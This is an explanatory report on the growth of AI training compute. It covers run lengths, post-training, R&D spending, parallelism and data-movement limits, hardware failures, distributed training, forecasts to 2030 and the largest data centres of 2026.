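| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | 4.9 |
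| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 45 |

Training Grok 3 took 1,100 times as much compute as training GPT-3, because the run lasted six times as long and the hardware did useful work 190 times as fast. Over the 4.7 years between the two models, training compute grew 4.4-fold a year, with run length growing 1.5-fold and speed 3.0-fold.

The same factors explain most of the difference between the general trends in clusters and training compute. The 2.5-fold yearly growth in clusters includes public systems, but companies carry out nearly all large training runs, and their leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year. Counting each chip at its fastest precision, whether 32, 16 or 8 bits, raises this to 3.0-fold. Training runs also became 1.4 times as long each year. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives 4.2, the yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured from 2018 to 2024.

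Annual growth of 4.2-fold falls short of the fivefold trend by a factor of about 1.2. Higher utilisation may account for part of the gap. Among 22 models with usable figures, utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, although the confidence interval includes no change. Developers may also have used a larger share of their chips for each run, or several clusters at once, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Some of the gap may be error, because the 90% interval for the fivefold trend extends from four to six.

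The contribution of lower precision is especially hard to measure. In the 2010s developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Training at 8 bits followed, but developers seldom report which precision they used, so Pilz's group could not tell when it became common. A chip's faster 8-bit mode does not speed up a run that still uses 16 bits. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits lower precision with an eightfold improvement over ten years, or about 1.2-fold a year, and longer runs with a fourfold increase.

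Developers also had capacity to spare. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned system could typically run about ten times as fast as the largest training run required, according to Pilz and colleagues. Training compute could therefore grow faster than clusters until companies used up this margin. Grok 3 used up much of it, as at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision its training run needed about 114,000 H100s, more than half of Colossus.

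### When longer runs stop helping

A longer training run uses more total compute without requiring more chips or a larger power supply. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a developer who starts a very long run commits to methods that may be out of date before the run finishes.

Epoch AI models this choice by assuming that the developer has a fixed deadline. Starting later allows better hardware and algorithms but leaves less time to use them. If progress makes each day of training more productive at a continuous rate g per year, the work that a run of length L can do by the deadline T is proportional to

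e^(g(T − L)) × L.

This is largest when L = 1/g. For a longer run, the developer would gain more from waiting than it would lose in training time.

Hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.35-fold a year. For hardware alone, the growth rate g is therefore ln 1.35, or 0.30, and the longest worthwhile training run lasts 1/g, or 3.3 years. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold a year. This adds ln 3, or 1.10, which raises g to 1.40 and shortens the limit to 8.6 months. If run length keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, it will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

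The result depends mainly on the rate of algorithmic progress. Twofold progress a year would put the limit at about 12 months, and sixfold progress, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, would put it at less than six months. Longer runs are physically possible. OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game *Dota 2*, trained for 296 days before its publication in 2019. An earlier version of Epoch AI's model included growing training budgets as a further reason to wait. The organisation now gives this less weight because it believes developers can add new chips during a run.

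The largest runs in the table also give some reason to doubt the date. Training compute grew 17-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 3, but the runs stayed at about three months. Most of the lengthening came earlier, between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If run lengths grew 1.4-fold a year from Grok 3's 90 days, they would reach 8.6 months only in the spring of 2028. If they have already levelled off, this source of growth ended years before the calculated limit.

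Once runs stop getting longer, growth falls from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold (5/1.4), unless developers add chips faster. Growth could be slower still. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the computing power used for leading runs grew only 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.3-fold growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Training runs can grow faster than that stock only by using a larger share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely.

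### GPT-5 and the missing estimates

Grok 4, released in July 2025, still has the largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By then, the compute used in a developer's largest run was becoming a poorer guide to the quality of its best model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that the company very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out earlier that year. Each previous whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before.

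Epoch AI attributes this to a change in post-training. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the kinds of attempts that succeed. Tripling the small amount of compute spent on post-training now improved models at least as much as tripling the large amount spent on pre-training.

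Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In an illustrative case, a developer that had needed $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training could get the same result with $20 million for pre-training and still $2 million for post-training. The saving varies between tests.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and gained from both the methods and the size, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments and a large supply of suitable problems, and each attempt takes more computation with a larger model. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon because Anthropic's models were ahead at programming and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run,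 although Epoch AI is unsure how much this influenced OpenAI's choice.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but most of the best models, including GPT-5, used less than three times as much as GPT-4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly outperform its rivals. The fivefold trend therefore describes the most expensive models, which were not always the most capable.

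Epoch AI expected the shift towards post-training to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and further growth would then require much more total compute. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, but warned that shortages of good training data or of problems for reinforcement learning might prevent this.

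The available evidence suggests that the prediction was right. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The *New York Times* put its training compute at nearly 10²⁷ operations, as quoted in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). That would be about twice Grok 4's total. The figure is plausible because Nvidia's Blackwell chips have about 2.5 times the 16-bit peak of an H100, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. But the fivefold trend, continued from Grok 4, would have reached 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, more than three times the reported figure.

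Apart from this newspaper figure, the closed models of 2026 have no public estimates. When developers of earlier language models disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores. This works only if models with similar scores used similar amounts of compute. It would tend to overestimate a model like GPT-5, which scored higher than GPT-4.5 after a smaller training run. Analysts also can't use these estimates to measure how much extra compute improves performance, because the estimates are based on an assumed relationship between the two.

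Even if developers disclosed everything, it would not always be clear which compute to count toward a model. Developers sometimes use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and the smaller model's total could include or exclude the compute used to train the larger one. Epoch AI raises this problem without proposing a rule.

### What OpenAI spent its computing on in 2024

A final training run also accounts for only a small part of a developer's computing. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024. It added this to the training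 figure to get $5 billion for research and development, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

Epoch AI estimated how much of this spending paid for finished models by calculating the cost of each model that OpenAI announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it multiplied the number of chips by a run length of 90 to 165 days and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the others, it converted estimates of training compute into costs. The final training runs together cost about $500 million, or 10% of research and development spending. The other 90% went on experiments at different scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

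The exact share is uncertain, but the general conclusion is fairly safe. Even with the highest value in every range, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The investor documents date from September 2024, so they include a projection for the last three months of the year. They also exclude Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products, which affects the inference total but not the comparison between final runs and research.

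Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. From these disclosures, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Their R&D compute budgets were $141 million and $216 million respectively, a few per cent of OpenAI's. Final runs' share of actual operations may differ from their share of spending. Chips often sit idle between experiments or after a failed job, so a dollar spent on research probably buys fewer useful FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run.

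Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally less on experiments, because they can copy methods that already worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this, but Z.ai spent a similar share on final runs to OpenAI. Much of MiniMax's final-run spending went on a video model whose cost the researchers could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without its family of video models, MiniMax's final-run share would be about 12% too.

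The low share taken by final runs helps explain how OpenAI's training run for GPT-5 could shrink while the company's demand for chips kept rising. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total than developing GPT-4.5.

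## How large one training run can get

Once training runs stop getting longer, a developer can increase training compute only by using more chips, or faster ones, on the same model. The chips must exchange results throughout the run, and these exchanges take up more of their time as more chips are added. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a run can get before the exchanges take up most of the chips' time. It uses a theoretical model because an experiment would have needed millions of chips.

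### Dividing a model among chips

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the chips process a batch of tokens and calculate a gradient, a list with one number per parameter for how a small change in it would affect the loss. An algorithm called the optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust every parameter. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so it can't begin until the current step finishes.

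A model with a trillion parameters and 100 layers, trained on 20 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, would require 1.25 million steps and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 16 bits per number, the parameters alone fill 2 terabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the developer has to divide the model as well as the batch. With 32,000 H100s, the developer could combine three methods of dividing the work.

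In data parallelism, which developers already used in the 2010s, copies of the model process different parts of the batch and then average their gradients. Here, 200 copies each process 80,000 tokens per step.

In pipeline parallelism, groups of chips hold different layers. Each copy in the example has 20 stages of five layers. Each stage passes its results to the next, and during the backward pass information travels in the opposite direction.

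Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer across several chips. Each stage here has eight chips, and each chip does an eighth of every multiplication. The chips have to combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications before they can go on.

Multiplying the three numbers gives 8 × 20 × 200 = 32,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that Falcon-180B, a model from 2023, was trained with the same combination on 4,096 chips, using eight-way tensor, eight-way pipeline and 64-way data parallelism. Mixture-of-experts models allow a fourth method, expert parallelism, in which different chips hold different experts and each token is sent to the chips that hold the experts selected for it.

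The table gives the amount of data each chip receives per step, calculated with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas for a simplified network.

| Method | What the chips exchange | When | Received per chip per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per step | 25 gigabytes |
| Pipeline parallelism | Outputs of a stage | Whenever tokens enter the next stage | 1.4 gigabytes |
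| Tensor parallelism | Partial results of a multiplication | In every layer, forwards and backwards | 100 gigabytes |

The network between servers delivers about 50 gigabytes per second to each chip, so the tensor-parallel traffic would take two seconds to cross it. Developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where eight chips share much faster connections.

Pipeline parallelism sends little data but can leave chips idle. If each copy's 80,000 tokens went through the pipeline together, only one of the 20 stages would be working at any time. Developers instead feed in small portions, or microbatches. With s stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

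(s − 1) / (s − 1 + m).

With 20 stages and 40 microbatches of 2,000 tokens, each stage is idle 32% of the time. A newer schedule can remove this idle time by postponing the part of the backward calculation that no other stage needs. It requires at least 2s − 1 microbatches, where s is the number of stages, or 39 in this case.

### A worked exchange of gradients

Each chip in the example holds 6.25 billion parameters, and the 200 chips that hold the same parameters, one in each copy, form a ring. Each chip divides its gradient into 200 pieces of about 31 million numbers. It sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that piece and sends the sum onwards. After 199 transfers, each chip has the complete total for one piece. Another 199 transfers carry the totals round the ring until every chip has all of them.

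By then each chip has received almost two numbers for every parameter it holds. At 16 bits per number, that is 25 gigabytes, which takes half a second to receive at 50 gigabytes per second. The arithmetic in each step takes 7.5 seconds at 40% of peak speed. Much of the exchange can happen during the arithmetic, so it hardly slows the run, which lasts about 108 days.

A developer might add more copies of the model to finish training sooner. Each copy would then process fewer tokens, but its gradients would be the same size.

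| Chips | Copies of the model | Tokens per copy per step | Arithmetic per step | Gradient exchange per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 200 | 80,000 | 7.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 320,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.75 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 3.2 million | 20,000 | 800 | 0.075 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

With 3.2 million chips, the exchange would take more than six times as long as the arithmetic. Dividing each copy among more chips would shorten the exchange but increase the other kinds of traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that very large clusters work best when all the methods are expanded together. A larger batch would also help, because each chip would do more arithmetic between exchanges.

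### The critical batch size

A gradient calculated from a batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient for all possible text. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the benefit shrinks quickly beyond a certain point, the critical batch size. In a formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, the improvement from one step is

largest possible improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size).

A batch a tenth of the critical size achieves 9% of the largest possible improvement, a batch of the critical size achieves 50%, and one ten times the critical size achieves 91%. The first tenfold increase speeds up training by a factor of 5.5, and the second by only 1.8.

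The limit on training runs therefore depends on how the critical batch size changes as models get larger. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) measured this in models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It defined the critical size as the largest batch that needs no more than 20% extra data to reach a given loss. Ten times as many parameters with the same amount of data raised the critical size by only about a fifth. More data had a much larger effect. The paper's fitted formula, as Epoch AI quotes it, is 17.75 × tokens^0.47, so ten times as much data roughly triples the critical batch size.

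For the trillion-parameter model, the formula gives a critical batch of about 32 million tokens, twice the assumed 16 million. This is a long extrapolation, since the run would use hundreds of times as much data as the experiments. *Power Lines* (2025) also finds that the critical batch size follows a power law in the amount of data. The optimiser matters too. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), the newer optimiser Muon reached a lower loss with large batches than the standard AdamW did with smaller ones.

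### The shortest possible step

Each training step takes a minimum amount of time, however many chips a developer uses, because the calculation has to go through the layers in order and each multiplication adds a delay before its result reaches the next chip. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny multiplication on an A100 and allowed the same again for the network, or about 9 microseconds in total.

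Their simplified network has two multiplications per layer in each direction. With 100 layers, a forward and backward pass contains 400 multiplications in sequence and takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months are long enough for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model could train on 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which is the right amount for 430 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The total comes to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. In general,

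largest training compute = 0.3 × (run length × batch size / shortest step)².

The factor of 0.3 comes from calculating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, with 20 tokens per parameter. The number of chips does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds however many are bought. Because of the square, doubling the batch size or the run length, or halving the delay, would raise the limit fourfold. However, according to Epoch AI, delays have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant property of the hardware.

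The result is 40,000 times Grok 4's training compute. At September 2024 rental prices, even 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

### Where efficiency starts to fall

Long before a run reaches that limit, its chips spend too much time moving data. If the run length and batch size are fixed, the number of chips has to grow in proportion to training compute, but the work in each step grows only with the square root of training compute. A run with 100 times the compute therefore gives each chip a tenth as much work per step. The chips then multiply smaller matrices, which requires fetching more numbers per operation. An H100 working at 8 bits needs matrices about 900 numbers on a side for the arithmetic to take as long as moving the data to and from memory.

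Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs to find the size at which utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For H100s, this was 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. The older A100 could go slightly further on ordinary models, to 3 × 10²⁸, because the H100's arithmetic had improved more than its connections.

Cutting every delay to a tenth would raise the 2 × 10²⁸ limit to 10²⁹, and connecting all the chips as fast as those inside a server would raise it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10³¹. These estimates leave out chip failures and assume that work is split equally among the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so the real limits would be somewhat lower.

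In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected developers to reach the threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach it in late 2027. But the threshold depends heavily on batch size. In their baseline, the critical batch size grows only with the sixth root of training compute. Zhang's results give faster growth, which would move the threshold to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's summary of the paper. A still faster growth rate, published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, would move it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that rather optimistic.

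Later training runs support the higher figures. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens, 16 times the 4 million assumed in the latency calculation. The original threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is therefore probably too low, although nobody has tested the batch sizes that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would need.

### Chip failures

A large run also has to keep going when hardware fails. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, about 78% of the unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Some faults slow the run without stopping it. One slow chip can hold up thousands of others waiting for its results, and the delay may look like a network fault.

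At Meta's rate of one unexpected interruption per chip every 5.8 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every 30 minutes, and a cluster of a million would have one every three minutes.

But reliability varies a lot between clusters. Meta reported an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips, according to *TrainMover* (2024). If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, the Llama cluster would have had one every half hour, six times as often as Meta recorded there. At the same rate per chip, a million chips would have one every 30 seconds.

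Developers limit the damage by checkpointing, which means regularly saving the parameters and the optimiser's data. After a failure they replace the broken machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means more work to repeat. If saving takes s seconds, restarting takes r seconds and failures are M seconds apart on average, the share of time lost with a checkpoint every c seconds is roughly

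s / c + c / (2M) + r / M.

The sum of the first two terms is smallest when c = √(2sM). The table applies this formula to Meta's failure rate, assuming that saving takes 10 seconds and restarting five minutes.

| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval between checkpoints | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 8 minutes | 7% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 27% |
| 1 million | 3 minutes | 1 minute | Almost all |

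A training run on a million chips would make hardly any progress, because the next failure would usually come before the restart had finished. If saving a checkpoint took one second and restarting took ten, the share of time lost would fall to about 16%. Saving to a neighbouring server's memory instead of to disk speeds up checkpoints, and keeping spare servers with the software already running speeds up restarts.

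Data parallelism offers another way to handle failures. A cluster of a million chips could hold 6,250 copies of the trillion-parameter model, and if one copy failed, the others could continue with a slightly smaller batch. The failed copy could then get the current parameters from a healthy one.

Recovering quickly from failures is a bigger problem than having enough spares. A million chips would have about 470 failures a day. If each failure put an eight-chip server out of use for a day, the developer would need spares for only 0.4% of the cluster. Epoch AI regards failures as an engineering problem that sets no fundamental limit. That seems right, provided the software can isolate a fault without stopping every chip.

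### Training across distant sites

A developer who cannot get enough power in one place could divide the run among several sites. Tensor parallelism is unsuitable because it exchanges data too often. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres through optical fibre, so 400 exchanges in sequence would add almost 10 seconds to every step. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, and a delay of a few dozen milliseconds matters little when a step lasts several seconds.

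The connection also has to carry the gradients fast enough. For the trillion-parameter model, two sites would each have to receive 2 terabytes per step. At a trillion bits per second, that takes 16 seconds, while the arithmetic for the step takes only 7.5 seconds. The developer could install more fibre or exchange data less often.

DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, exchanges data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average the total changes to their parameters. A second optimiser then applies the average to a shared model, from which all the sites continue. With an exchange every 500 steps, the two sites in the example would spend 16 seconds exchanging data after about an hour of arithmetic. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues. But the copies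 drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged change may be less useful than 500 ordinary steps. In the original experiments, training on eight groups of chips matched ordinary training, but the models had at most 400 million parameters.

Much of the work on such methods aims at training over the public internet, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes from linking one company's data centres. In April 2025 Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported the first distributed training run of a model with about 30 billion parameters, INTELLECT-2. He had predicted that a run of this size would happen by then. He also argued that such methods could let groups of organisations pool their chips, which would weaken policies that assume only a few companies can train powerful models. But INTELLECT-2's developers started from an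 existing model and improved it by reinforcement learning. Most of the computation in that kind of training goes into generating attempts at problems, which separate sites can do with little communication. INTELLECT-2 is therefore weak evidence about whether such methods can pre-train a large model from scratch.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, examines a much larger run on a hypothetical network of 23 sites linked by dedicated fibre. The sites are in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the plants would supply 10 gigawatts to about 3.7 million Nvidia chips. At 30% utilisation, the chips would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times as much as Grok 4's training run.

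The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allows 0.25 seconds per step for sites to exchange gradients, which would add at most five days to the run. Signal delay takes up a tenth of the 0.25 seconds. Sending the gradients in the remaining time requires 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

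The network would still be a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres, not counting the chips.

The batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which Epoch AI extrapolated from *Power Lines*, is the assumption most open to doubt. Zhang's formula gives about 280 million for the same amount of data. With that batch size, each step would last only 1.2 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds could lengthen the run by 18%. With DeepSeek V3's batch size of 63 million tokens, each step would last 0.27 seconds, and the exchange could almost double the training time. More fibre would shorten the exchange, but not below the signal delay of about 25 milliseconds.

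Epoch AI also assumes that the developer has solved how to coordinate chips within each site. That could be the harder problem, because 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is above Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's original threshold for ordinary models and close to the one for mixture-of-experts models.

Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. A few linked sites can therefore probably share a run, but both cases were much smaller than a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power. A distributed run has more connections that can fail and requires permits in more places. A developer might also discover a better training method that needs more communication than distant sites can support.

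### Epoch AI's study of growth to 2030

Communication and failures still leave room for much larger runs. In August 2024, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing roughly fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published that month, examined whether such a run would be technically possible by 2030 by comparing the limits from signal delay, electricity, chip production and training data.

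| Constraint | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Signal delay | Does not depend on supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

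Epoch AI considered all the constraints together and concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

Epoch AI projected that the power capacity of US data centres would grow by 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90, and that about 30 gigawatts of this would be available for AI. It guessed that the largest company might have a third of that AI capacity and use 80% of its share, or about 8 gigawatts, for one training run. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts. It would use 5,000 times as much computation as the Llama 3.1 405B run but only 200 times as much power, because Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, developers to switch to 8-bit numbers and runs to last three times as long.

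The 80% share is probably too high. According to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, the power used for AI is currently split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If only a third of the company's share were available, the run would have 3.3 gigawatts instead of 8. Epoch AI argued that a company could postpone other work when it started its largest run. But the company would then have to turn away customers or stop many of its experiments for months.

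The study identified two bottlenecks in chip supply: the packaging that joins processors to their memory, and the manufacture of the memory itself. It assumed that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30–100% a year, and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last year's. In the median projection, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

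#### How much training data is there?

The study estimated that web pages indexed by search engines contain about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates, more than 30 times the largest training set then known. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on all of it once would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The supply of text was projected to grow by about 50% by 2030, much more slowly than training sets were growing. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, slightly more than all the indexed text projected for 2030.

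Developers would not want to use all of that text. FineWeb, a public training set, contains only about 15% of the tokens collected for it. But developers can train on good text several times, and the study allowed for up to ten repetitions.

It also counted images and video. The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which would add about 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. But the plausible range is 2 to 290 tokens per image or second, and nobody knows how much training on video improves a model's ability to reason or write. Since training compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, a 50-fold uncertainty about the data makes the size of the largest run uncertain by a factor of more than 2,000.

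The study left out synthetic data, which is text that models write. Developers can generate many answers and keep the correct ones, which works best where checking is easy, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimated that generating a full training set this way would roughly double the cost of a run. Quality might also decline as models learned from other models' output. Reinforcement learning relies on a similar process and has made the supply of human text less of a limit, at least for problems whose answers can be checked.

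#### How the estimate has held up

So far, training compute has closely followed the study's projection. Fourfold annual growth from August 2024 would have given about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026, close to the total reported for GPT-6 Astra. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the compute used in the largest run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from then on.

The supply of power and chips has also kept up. The largest operating site, at 1.04 gigawatts, has already reached the bottom of the range for a single campus. The study's assumptions imply that the capacity of chips sold grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports 2.5-fold growth.

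In a later paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still describes continued growth as feasible. It lists loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. The 2024 study estimated that the cluster needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not try to predict whether companies would pay for such a run.

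The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic about the years that follow. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that natural text will run out at about the same time. At that pace, an increase like the one in the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. This forecast is compatible with a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around 2030 if the slowdown starts in 2029, but not if it starts in 2027, because a third as many doublings a year would reduce fourfold annual growth to about 1.6-fold.

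## 2026: what has been built and how fast it is growing

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected a single campus to supply between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030. By the end of November 2026, two sites could already each supply more than a gigawatt to their computing equipment. The table shows the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database of AI data centres. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

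| Site | Chip owner | IT power | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 809 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 878 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 827 |

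Colossus 2 first took the lead in power in June, lost it to New Carlisle in October and regained it in late November. Earlier in November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, so New Carlisle ranked first by power and Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. The newer figure of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 corresponds to 1,246 megawatts.

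The two rankings differ because the sites use different chips. New Carlisle runs Amazon's Trainium2. In October 2025 it had about 500,000 of these operating, equivalent to 300,000 H100s, on 398 megawatts, or about 1,330 watts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, which fill Colossus 2, need about 850 watts for the same peak speed, and an H100 needs about 1,450. Abilene, which also has B300s, therefore has more computing capacity than New Carlisle on a fifth less power.

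Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are close together, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings don't have to be networked, so the table doesn't show how many chips could work on one training run.

### How Epoch AI estimates the size of a site

Owners rarely publish the exact power or chip count of a working data centre, so Epoch AI relies heavily on what is visible from outside. Its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the area for cleared land and found buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

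Cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. The researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to features such as the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 211.7 megawatts by the industry's usual rule.

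That agreement may be partly because the researchers adjusted the model to fit their reference data. Where they could compare the model with another estimate, its results were 77% to 118% of the reference value. Judging by product specifications, errors could reach a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Misidentifying the equipment can also cause a large error. When the researchers treated air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

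Permits are a second source, because diesel generators pollute the air and an operator has to tell the authorities how many it will install and how large they are. Backup generators often match a site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites they increasingly cover only part of it.

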